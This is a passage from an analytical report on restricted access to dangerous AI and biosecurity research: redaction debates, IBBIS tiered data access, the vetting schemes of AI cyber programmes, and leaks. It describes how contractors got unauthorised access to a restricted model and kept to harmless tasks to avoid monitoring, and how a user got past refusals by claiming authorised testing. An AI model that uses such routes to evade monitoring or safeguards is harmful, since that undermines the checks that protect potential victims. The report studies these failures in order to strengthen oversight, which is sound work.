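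A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, attended by many flu researchers, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The participants saw no practical way to set up restricted distribution quickly, because nobody had settled who would hold the information, who could receive it and on what conditions. Public health laboratories in countries with outbreaks were among the obvious recipients. Both viruses derived from strains first isolated in such countries, Indonesia and Vietnam, whose governments had reason to resent supplying samples and then having to apply for the results.

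The H5N1 papers were even harder to redact because the finding that laboratories needed was also the dangerous detail. Laboratories that monitor wild viruses wanted to know which mutations had allowed H5N1 to spread between mammals, so that they could look out for them, but somebody trying to make a dangerous virus would want the same list. The Toronto worm research is easier to redact, because a company can watch for unusual network traffic or fix its misconfigured machines without seeing the worm's code.

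In March 2012 the advisory board looked at revised versions of both papers and changed its mind. It supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The board cited new information about the risks and benefits, and the authors had clarified parts of their results. Board member Michael Osterholm complained afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that outcome. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

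The scheme collapsed before any researcher had applied, so it doesn't show whether approved scientists could have checked the work or kept it safe. People sometimes cite this episode as proof that redaction doesn't work for science, but it is better evidence that nobody should recommend redaction before someone is ready to distribute the withheld details.

### How the Paraphrase Project shares its data

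Microsoft and its partners made the second attempt with a study called the Paraphrase Project, which tested the software that companies making DNA to order use to catch requests for dangerous sequences. The software mostly compares each order with known threats. The researchers used AI protein-design tools to rewrite 72 proteins, made up of 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. The new sequences differed from the originals, but computer predictions suggested that many would fold into similar shapes. Some screening tools missed most of the versions that were most likely to work.

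The team treated this as a software company would treat a zero-day. It kept the problem confidential, worked with the makers of the screening tools on fixes, and distributed the fixes to DNA companies before publishing. This made the remaining secret less dangerous. Neither the flu researchers nor the Toronto team had that advantage, and nobody can issue a patch for misconfigured machines in general.

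Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, recalled in a company podcast that the team submitted a version to *Science* with sensitive details removed and explained why, but the reviewers asked for some of the details anyway. *Science* then accepted a system of controlled access run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, and published the paper in October 2025. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, this was, to the company's knowledge, the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

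The researchers first had to decide what to withhold. For each item, they asked what harm someone could do with it and how much easier publication would make that harm, given that the design tools were already public. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said this let them publish much more than they had in an early draft released in December 2024. Readers who had seen other papers on AI and biosecurity told her this one was more convincing because it contained data.

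They sorted what remained by hazard. The rewritten protein sequences alone might save a malicious person the work of setting up the tools. Combining them with the screening results is more dangerous because it reveals which sequences the software missed. The code is the most sensitive because it would provide the whole process ready-made. An applicant who wants to check a table of results may therefore need access to much less than one who wants to rerun the study.

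To get any of this, a researcher sends IBBIS a request stating their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews it. Alexanian said the approach is to look for reasons to keep a person out, assuming that most people with a recognisable institution and a reason for wanting the data should get it. People without an affiliation can explain why they have none. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can dispute.

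Approved users sign an agreement that is suited to what they receive and includes non-disclosure terms. The exact terms determine how useful this access is to science, because a researcher who finds a mistake must be able to publish enough evidence to persuade others. The agreement is also the main protection once the files leave IBBIS, which then has the same problem as anyone else who hands over a copy.

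Under the scheme, IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes, and Microsoft has provided an endowment to pay for the work. These are sensible precautions for data that may lose their sensitivity fairly soon. James Diggans, who co-wrote the study, said the design tools it used were already two years old and that he wanted somebody to repeat the exercise every six months.

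A private nonprofit also avoids one of the difficulties that defeated the flu plan, because the Freedom of Information Act covers only federal agencies. Export rules can still apply to what the nonprofit sends abroad. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) applies a similar idea to access to the design tools themselves.

The arrangement took a long time to work out. Bruce Wittmann, who led the technical work, said the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two and the team wrote a paper within a month. The team then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to publish and how. He hopes other teams can now copy the system and skip most of that delay. The Toronto team could perhaps have done so, though a committee of biologists would not be well qualified to judge who should get access to a computer worm.

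### Has anyone used it to check the result?

There seem to be no public figures on how many people have asked IBBIS for the data, how many requests it has approved or how long it takes to decide. Without these figures, it is difficult to tell whether the scheme works or whether nobody has tried to use it.

Largely the same team published a follow-up in July 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). They cut the DNA encoding 5,505 of the earlier sequences into about 700,000 overlapping fragments, because a malicious customer might order a dangerous gene in pieces. Without further changes, two of the four screening tools reliably recognised the threat from fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. The other two did worse, but newer versions of them improved. The study shows that the stored data can support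 more than one paper, but it isn't an independent check, because the team included Wittmann, Horvitz, Diggans and Alexanian. Its supplementary data are also available only through IBBIS.

Wittmann and colleagues also point to a way of testing the danger without dangerous material. The original study used computer models to predict that the rewritten proteins might still work. An earlier laboratory follow-up put harmless proteins through a similar process. Its results suggested that the design tools may not be able to change a protein enough for updated software to miss it while keeping it functional. Wittmann was an author of both studies, but outsiders can check the follow-up much more easily because any laboratory could repeat it without asking for a toxin.

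Harmless stand-ins could help test some cybersecurity claims. A program that only leaves a marker file on each machine would show whether an agent can gain access. The method is less useful for a worm, because its ability to break in and spread is dangerous whatever it does on arrival.

### Agent papers and the conferences that publish them

Most AI agent papers have nothing as elaborate as IBBIS. In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released an early and much-discussed example, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They gave a GPT-4 agent the public descriptions of 15 known flaws, and it exploited 87% of them. Every other model they tried exploited none. They withheld the agent's prompt but offered to provide it on request.

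The security researcher Chris Rohlf was unconvinced because working exploits for most of the flaws were easy to find online and the agent could search the web. The agent may have worked out attacks from the descriptions, or it may have found and run other people's. Publishing the prompt alone would not have shown which it did. Full logs of what the agent read and did probably would have, but logs are among the things researchers are most reluctant to publish.

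Later projects differ in what they withhold, which affects how much outsiders can check. If *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* publishes its testing software as planned, others can run the same test with their own attacks. The anonymised outcomes in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* let readers redo the statistics but not confirm that the researchers recorded each outcome correctly.

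An offer to share on request, such as the one Fang's team made, is less reliable than it appears. The author may change jobs, stop answering email or prefer not to help a critic, and there is usually no committee to appeal to. The IBBIS scheme deals with most of these problems, and the endowment pays in good part for that work.

Academic conferences can already check work that stays private. Many computing conferences ask a committee to examine the code and data behind accepted papers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which runs the large security conference CCS, awards separate badges for artifacts that reviewers have evaluated and for artifacts that are publicly available. A paper can earn the first kind without the second, as long as the reviewers get access. A team could therefore keep its agent private and still have outside reviewers confirm that it does what the paper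 reports.

Other rules encourage openness. Since 2025 the USENIX Security Symposium, another leading conference, has expected authors to share their artifacts by default and to justify in the paper anything they withhold. This seems a reasonable default for offensive research too, because it makes authors defend each omission, and some omissions, such as the name of the Toronto team's model, might be hard to defend.

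Artifact reviewers are volunteers with little time, and they generally confirm only that the software runs and gives roughly the reported results. They don't usually try it on new targets, as a sceptic about the Toronto worm would want. Few have an isolated network on which to run such software safely, but they could work remotely on machines in the authors' laboratory, so the code would never leave the building. Guan and colleagues recommend that independent reviewers examine the containment of autonomous agents separately from the science, and the same session could cover both.

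### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from an independent team that obtained a restricted artifact through the official route, tested it and published its findings, including any failures. For the Toronto worm, that team should choose its own machines and flaws, include some well-defended machines, and run the worm with and without its library of attack guidance. If the worm still spread without the library, or with guidance written by people who had not seen the network, that would largely remove the main doubt about the result. The artifact's holder would have to agree in advance not to veto an unfavourable report.

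Nobody has publicly reported such a test of the worm or of the Paraphrase data, so the case for publishing findings without the artifacts is stronger in principle than in practice. O'Reilly's objections and the arithmetic of the worm's success rate show that readers can learn a fair amount from a redacted paper, though they can check its counts more easily than its explanations.

The security benefit of redaction also needs testing. Someone could give the redacted worm paper to a few competent engineers in a secure laboratory, tell a similar group only that such a worm exists, and compare how far each group got in a month. If the group with the paper did much better, the redactions were too light. If both groups succeeded quickly, the redactions hindered science and added very little safety. The same trial could compare versions of the paper with different omissions, which would give authors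 evidence for deciding what to leave out.

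## How applicants are vetted, and what vetting misses

In August 2026 OpenAI measured how much its approval changes what a user can get from its models. It wrote requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login, and counted how often each model completed them. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model with its ordinary safeguards on, completed 1.5%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained for security work and offers only to approved users, completed 95.0%. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. OpenAI reported all three figures in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

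OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers of approved users. Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, removes the filters that screen security requests to general models. Daybreak Red also gives access to the models trained for security. With Blue access, Sol still completed only 2.0% of the test requests, so almost all of the increase in completed requests comes with Red access.

The 2.0% result may make Blue look safer than it is, because the test measures willingness, not skill. OpenAI also reports that Sol with Blue access beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard version of ExploitBench, in which an agent has to turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. Sol evidently does not refuse all exploit work, and a hostile Blue user could probably get more out of it than the 2.0% suggests.

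### Who can apply for what

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking reported flaws. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and Specialized Access covers attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. All three include Claude Mythos 5.2, so an independent researcher with a paid account can now apply for a class of model that about 50 organisations had in April. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vetting therefore now determines how many safeguards apply to a user, rather than who can use the model at all, as it did under Glasswing.

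OpenAI started from the opposite principle and moved the other way, so the two companies now run rather similar schemes. It began in February with an automated identity check, then added tiers in April for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In September it limited the strongest security features of a new general model, Astra, to a small group of testers. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated a "critical" cyber risk, and the company conceded that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Fried's (2026) *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. By November, Astra refused fewer requests from Red organisations, but Blue users still had the standard safeguards.

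Biologists have proposed two comparable schemes, but neither is in operation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, published Carter and Butchello's framework for biological AI tools. The Biosecurity Data Levels, which researchers proposed in February 2026, would restrict data instead of tools. The researchers argue that a model cannot easily learn a dangerous skill without examples of it.

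| Programme | Who may get access | Main conditions | What approval gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber, February 2026 | Individuals and teams; by invitation for the most permissive models | Identity check, usage rules | Fewer blocks on high-risk security work |
| Daybreak Blue, August 2026 | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, defensive purpose; a physical security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on many general models |
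| Daybreak Red, August 2026 | Organisations, with rare exceptions | Separate approval, stronger verification, login through the employer's account system | GPT-5.6-Cyber and fewer refusals on general models |
| Astra limits, September 2026 | A small group of testers, later Red organisations | Selection by OpenAI, later Red approval | Fewer security refusals on Astra |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | A limited number of Red organisations | Approval for this model, approved network addresses, extra monitoring | OpenAI's strongest security model |
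| Anthropic's Project Glasswing, April and June 2026 | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Code on which many people depend; security requirements met before access | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic's verification route for Mythos 5.2 | Individuals at the lowest tier, organisations at all three | Identity or business check and attested security; proof of offensive work higher up; US government involvement at the top | Mythos 5.2 with safeguards that depend on the tier |
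| NTI framework, January 2026 | Everyone at risk level 1, then progressively fewer people up to level 4 | Affiliation, then proof of identity and a reason, then a specific project | Hosted use or the full model |
| Biosecurity Data Levels (proposed) | Everyone at level 0, then progressively fewer people up to level 4 | Checks and security that rise with the level | Data on viruses that could train a dangerous model |

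### Checks before admission

Vetting usually begins with an identity check. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government document and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI sends companies to Persona, an outside identity-checking firm, before deciding for itself whether they are suitable, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. These checks make users accountable and also let the provider apply a rule to some users without applying it to all. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone when the US government barred foreign users from them, because it had no immediate way to tell who was foreign.

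The main burden on applicants is the loss of privacy. Techzine notes that, depending on the method, Anthropic may store a scan of the identity document, a photo or video, and a template of the person's face. One person whom Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that they could lose funding or face intimidation because of their research interests. Even with these checks, a hostile applicant might get through under his own name, use somebody else's, or have an honest colleague apply.

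The next check is affiliation, which mostly relies on a judgement that an employer has already made. For tools at risk level 2, Carter and Butchello suggest checking for an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation of the applicant's position. Such checks take minutes, but they favour people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poor ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than software to weigh the evidence.

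Anthropic checks the organisation, which then chooses who gets access. An approved organisation can name up to 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. Defense Access has no default limit, and on one type of business plan it covers every user automatically. The employer may never have asked whether a given member of staff should have an attack tool, so a hostile employee doesn't need a false identity or have to apply to Anthropic.

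Affiliation can also count against an applicant. Anthropic considers whether an applicant could be forced to hand over its access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest security firm could fail on either ground. Even applicants with good credentials can be excluded by location, because OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

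Both companies then ask applicants to describe the security work they want to do. This is easy for an honest applicant unless it involves a client's secrets, but a dishonest one can invent a description with little more effort. A better description is therefore not much better evidence that the work is legitimate. The hacker whom Uren described simply told the models that he was doing authorised tests.

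At risk level 4, Carter and Butchello would have the holder look at grant papers, confirm that the institution supports the project and contact someone else there who knows about it. Companies that make DNA to order often go further with dangerous sequences and ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer, so a liar would need an accomplice or a forged document. OpenAI would struggle to phone a colleague of every Blue applicant, but IBBIS, which holds the Paraphrase data and also reviews intended use, has far fewer likely applicants and can read each request closely.

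OpenAI also weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce access, but it doesn't test whether applicants are honest, and it presumably favors those who are already prominent.

Track record matters most for the offensive tiers. A penetration testing firm applying for Red Team Access can satisfy Anthropic's evidence requirement with one recognised accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident responders, authority to assign CVE numbers, or a recent CVE credit (public acknowledgement for finding a flaw). A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive qualifications, and a recent client reference or redacted document from its work. Anthropic wants records it can check independently, and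 usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

All of this is better evidence of competence than of good intentions, and a dangerous applicant may well be competent. A CVE credit is also weaker evidence of skill than it used to be, because AI models have made flaws easier to find. Requiring a company to have been registered for at least a year deters somebody who wants to set one up and attack next week, but not a group that is willing to wait or that buys an existing firm. It also delays access for honest new firms.

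Requirements for the applicant's own security address carelessness more than malice. Red Team applicants must attest that they control the devices their staff use, limit outgoing network traffic, carry out background checks and use logins that a fake sign-in page cannot capture. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key, a small device that proves their identity at login. It first set a deadline of 1 September and later gave existing users until 1 October.

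A company that restricts access can verify some of these conditions itself. OpenAI's system checks which model of security key a user has, and Anthropic's keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the rules. For background checks and control of devices, the company relies on the applicant's word unless somebody inspects. The requirements also inconvenience honest users. According to OpenAI, anyone who loses access to every sign-in method must wait 48 hours even with a recovery key, and may lose the account permanently without one. None of these conditions stops an approved user from passing on a finished exploit. An applicant's contractors may also be less careful than the applicant, a weakness that the Mythos vendor incident exposed at Anthropic itself.

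Finally, the applicant accepts terms. OpenAI bars approved users from reselling access or passing it to customers, and requires explicit authorisation for tests on other people's systems. Anthropic accepts applications from security firms that want to use the model for clients, but those clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. These terms reduce the number of people who need vetting, because the firms' clients don't use the model themselves.

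Access agreements require lawyers, and the smaller organisations that Carter and Butchello interviewed counted legal fees among the main costs of managing access. There is no standard agreement template for biological AI tools. Agreements also don't screen out hostile applicants, who can sign without intending to comply.

### Monitoring, renewal and removal

Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme with the way banks guard against money laundering by establishing who a customer is, learning what normal activity looks like and examining high-risk customers more closely. Monitoring can catch people who lied their way through the earlier checks, because they eventually have to use the model for their real purpose. But requests are as ambiguous in a log as they are at the filter, because an authorised attack on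 a bank and a criminal one can look nearly the same.

Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It lets some customers keep an existing exemption, which protects their secrets but leaves little to examine after an attack. It is also preparing a system that will run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber check in more often when a user asks for high-risk work, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*.

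Honest users have reason to care what happens to these records. In late October, OpenAI told Blue users with personal accounts that it would use their session data "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Some objected that the company would be training a competitor on their work. Fouad Matin of OpenAI then told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. A researcher who doesn't believe this may take sensitive work to an open-weight model.

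The provider's monitoring also covers only its own service. Alex Goller of Illumio, which sells tools for containing intrusions, said in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) that customers must themselves control what an agent can reach on their networks. Goller has a commercial interest in saying so, but he is right that a provider cannot wall off a customer's network from outside.

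Approvals become outdated as people change jobs and companies change owners. OpenAI continuously checks whether individuals have kept the required account security on. Those who switch it off can lose their approval, and must then repeat the identity check. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to set a date on which every approved user must repeat the full vetting. When Anthropic reorganised its programme in October, it moved existing Glasswing members to its highest tier without reapproval for current models. This spared organisations it already knew well another review, but it also meant relying on an earlier judgement for newer models.

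Removal can also go wrong. During the summer OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed the affected individuals from Blue, then apologised and invited them to reapply under the current requirements. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on the company's user forum, one person described having approval for more than a month, losing it and then failing the new check. Neither an outsider nor, apparently, the user could tell whether the first decision was wrong, the second was wrong, or the requirements had changed in between.

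At that point OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. By November it offered some people another attempt, but its support staff still could not override a result or say which check had produced it. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days and recommends that they include stronger evidence. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

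### Why rare hostility makes both kinds of error matter

Suppose that 5,000 people apply to a programme and 10 of them are hostile. The vetting is good: it rejects 90% of the hostile applicants and only 5% of the honest ones. (These numbers are invented, since nobody outside the companies knows the real ones, and the companies may not either.)

The programme rejects nine hostile applicants and admits one. It also rejects 5% of 4,990 honest people, or about 250. The share of hostile people among those admitted is

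(0.002 × 0.10) ÷ (0.002 × 0.10 + 0.998 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0002,

or about 1 in 4,700, compared with 1 in 500 among the applicants. So vetting has made the group of users more than nine times safer. Yet it has turned away nearly 28 honest people for every hostile one, and the one it missed has the tool.

Nearly all applicants are honest, so even a low rate of wrongful refusal leaves many defenders without the tool. Wrongful approvals also matter, because one hostile user with a strong attack agent could harm many organisations.

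Stricter vetting quickly increases the number of honest applicants refused. If the holder could catch 99% of hostile applicants by refusing 20% of honest ones, the expected number of hostile admissions would fall from 1 to 0.1, but the number of honest applicants refused would rise from 250 to nearly 1,000. Whether the roughly 750 extra refusals are worth it depends on the artifact. They probably are not for a hosted model that the holder monitors and can cut off, but they might be for a collection of zero-day exploits that recipients download.

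Letting refused applicants try again also changes the balance. If each tried once more and the two decisions were independent, the number of honest people refused would fall from 250 to about 12, while the expected number of hostile applicants admitted would rise from 1 to 1.9. Real decisions are not independent, since an applicant who still lacks a required document will probably fail again. But the figures still support allowing an appeal if the applicant has to bring new evidence and the reviewer can see the old application. Banning appeals saves the holder some staff time but leaves most of its mistakes uncorrected.

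The example leaves out careless users, who are probably much more common than hostile ones. If 1% of the people admitted protected their accounts badly, there would be about 47 weak accounts in addition to the one hostile user, and an outsider would need to break into only one of them to get access. Requirements about keys and devices may therefore prevent more harm than closer checks on applicants' intentions.

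Hostile applicants are also too rare for any programme to learn its detection rate just by waiting for them to apply. Even if the holder later learned who the 10 hostile applicants were, and vetting had caught 9 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

### What background checks do about insiders

The best-known attack attributed to a vetted scientist was the mailing of anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in September and October 2001. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

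If the FBI was right, Ivins would have passed almost every check described above. He was who he said he was, worked for a respected institution and needed anthrax for his work on vaccines against it. He also had a long record of good research, for which the army decorated him in 2003.

After the attacks, Congress strengthened what is now the Federal Select Agent Program. An earlier law had regulated transfers of dangerous pathogens between laboratories but did not require a check on each person who handled them. Now any laboratory that holds a listed pathogen or toxin must register with the government, and the FBI must check everyone who needs access. It searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records for specific disqualifying facts, such as a serious conviction or a suspected link to a terrorist group. Approval lasts at most three years.

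This check catches people who already have a disqualifying record in a database. Ivins had none, and he kept his access until late 2007, several years after the new checks began. After his death, a panel of behavioural experts read his medical files and concluded that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance. He had signed forms that allowed the army to consult those files, but nobody had followed up.

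Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous biological agents have had to assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it afterwards, partly by asking colleagues to report worrying behaviour. These checks are intrusive, and staff who expect questions about their mental health may avoid getting help. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against a national reliability programme for researchers who work with these agents. It found little evidence that such programmes can identify people who will become dangerous.

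Background checks on an AI programme's users will have much the same limits. They can exclude someone with a relevant conviction and may discourage others from applying. They do little to stop a trusted employee who later becomes angry, frightened or short of money, and some vetted insiders have sold exploits. Hosted access adds a protection that Ivins's laboratory lacked, because a hosted model can record who asked for what, provided that the holder keeps the records and each user has a separate account. In the Ivins case, investigators took years to settle on a suspect, partly because many people had been able to take spores from the same source without leaving a clear trace.

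### Figures that would show whether vetting works

None of the AI programmes in the table appears to publish how many applicants it refuses, how many users it removes or how many approved users it catches misusing a model. Anthropic has counted the organisations it admitted to Glasswing, and OpenAI has described the scale it wants to reach, but those numbers only measure the size of the programmes. The NTI framework and the Biosecurity Data Levels have no applicants to count. The Select Agent Program publishes more. Its annual reports give the number of registered laboratories and inspections, and how many thefts, losses and accidental releases the laboratories reported.

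Vetting would be easier to judge if holders published the number of applications, approvals and refusals for each tier, the reasons for refusal and the time each decision took. These figures would show whether independent researchers and applicants from poorer countries fail more often than large companies. The number of refusals a holder reverses on appeal would help estimate how many honest people it turns away, though it would miss those who give up. OpenAI has a reason not to tell applicants which check they failed, since the answer might help a liar do better next time, but that reason doesn't apply to annual totals.

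Measuring how often hostile applicants get in requires a deliberate test. An outside team could submit applications with false identities, invented projects or weak security, and only a few people at the company, none of them reviewers, would know. If the reviewers rejected 90 of 100 such applications, the true rejection rate for applicants of that kind would probably lie between about 83% and 95%, a far more useful estimate than ten real attackers could provide. The testers would have to imitate patient and well-funded applicants as well as clumsy ones. Inspectors could also visit a random sample of approved organisations and report how many had the controls they claimed to have.

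Figures on misuse are harder to interpret. A programme might remove nobody because it admits only honest people, or because its monitoring catches nothing. It could find out which by having supervised testers with approved accounts break the rules on purpose, then publishing how many it noticed and how long it took to cut them off.

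## Leaks and escapes from restricted AI programmes

Vetting protects an artifact only if the artifact stays with the people who passed the checks. In the best-documented leak from a restricted AI security programme, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's suppliers without passing any checks. This apparently happened on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced Project Glasswing.

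The table lists the main public cases. It leaves out accidents in which an approved user's agent attacked somebody, because nothing leaked in those.

| Case | Route | What outsiders got | Time until the holder found out | Publicly known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Meta's language model, 2023 | Someone posted the files online | A copy | Very short, since the post was public | No major attack traced to it |
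| "Miqu", a Mistral model, 2024 | An employee of an early customer posted it | A copy | Days | None known |
| New York University's ransomware prototype, 2025 | The team uploaded it to a malware-scanning service | A copy | Up to a few weeks | A false alarm |
| Anthropic's models without biological filters, 2025–26 | A wrong setting on traffic from vendors | Access | 11 months | None found |
| Claude Code's scaffold, March 2026 | A mistake in a routine update | A copy | Hours | None traced to the code |
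| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Contractors at vendors | Access | About two weeks | None known |

The two leaks of access took the longest to discover, partly because the copies in the table appeared in public, where the holder could hardly miss them. The table would not include a stolen copy that the thief kept private.

### The Mythos vendor incident

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, was the first public account and relied on an unnamed person and documents. According to that person, a handful of users in a private online forum gained access on announcement day and had used the model regularly since. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The access is therefore well supported,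 but the date and method depend more on the source's word.

One member of the group reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the group guessed the model's online location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The same people had already used other unreleased Anthropic models, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*. If so, Anthropic probably protected its most restricted model with access controls that were already weak before the Mythos programme began.

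On 22 April, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*.

The company described the outcome in August, in a 186-page report on the risks of its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic received an outside tip in April and then confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to write and grade training examples, had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key on models outside their assigned work. They had this access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it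 included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Nobody took the model's parameters or reached customer data.

This case is very probably the one Bloomberg reported, although The Next Web does not connect them. Bloomberg published its story exactly two weeks after the announcement, and both accounts involve contractors at a vendor. Bloomberg's source described a guessed address, while Anthropic described a flaw that yielded a key. Both could be true, because an outsider needs an address to send requests to and permission to send them.

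Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, but its own monitoring had apparently not raised the alarm during the previous two weeks or so. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the contractors' access ran through the vendor environment instead of Anthropic's normal service, which may be why the monitoring missed it.

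Nobody has reported an attack that used this access, and the group described itself as curious. But according to Tom's Hardware, its members kept to harmless tasks to avoid notice, so the incident does not show whether Anthropic would have spotted an attack.

The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. He would worry most about distillation, or training a new model on an old one's answers, because it can give someone with leaked access something close to a copy of the model. Anthropic counts distillation as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and they make the new model clearly better at high-risk tasks. A script recording one transcript every two minutes could collect that many in two weeks. There is no public sign that this group tried.

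David Lindner, chief information security officer at the security firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. But this leak did not come from a partner. Although Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, other people could also reach the model. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access. A spy agency could certainly recruit a contractor, but this incident is not evidence that one did.

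### Eleven months without biological filters

The same August report disclosed a larger failure on the platforms that Anthropic's vendors use. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working through vendors had around 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models without the biological filters. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of anything they would have flagged.

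These people had permission to use the models, but nobody had decided to give them this more permissive version. The vendors had vetted them. Anthropic admitted that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for, and that someone who wanted the access could probably have got hired.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything these users had typed for signs of misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the others from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, though apart from 30 randomly chosen safety tests, people read only what the model had flagged. Anthropic concluded that there were now more likely to be other gaps of this kind that it didn't know about.

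### Copies that nobody could recall

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the parameters to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then anyone could get one. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on ordinary laptops, and a team at Stanford had cheaply trained it to follow instructions.

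No major attack has been publicly traced to the leaked files, but this is weak evidence of safety because nobody can monitor what people do with a private copy. The leak mattered less after July 2023, when Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Even without the leak, restricting the original model would have protected little after its first five months.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu online. Within days, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of the company's older models, leaked by an employee of an early customer. Vetting should in principle have prevented this leak. Mistral had watermarked the copy. A watermark can help the owner recognise a leaked model and perhaps work out who leaked it, which gives recipients a reason to be careful.

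Anthropic also accidentally exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly accessible database a few days before the Claude Code leak, according to Digital Applied. Fortune learned of Mythos from material in that database.

The case most like the Toronto worm came from New York University, where researchers built a prototype of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. A language model wrote much of the attack code while the program ran. During testing, the researchers uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus programs and shares them with security companies. The antivirus company ESET found it there in August 2025, named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. About a week later, ESET reported that the researchers had contacted the company and that PromptLock closely resembled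 their prototype.

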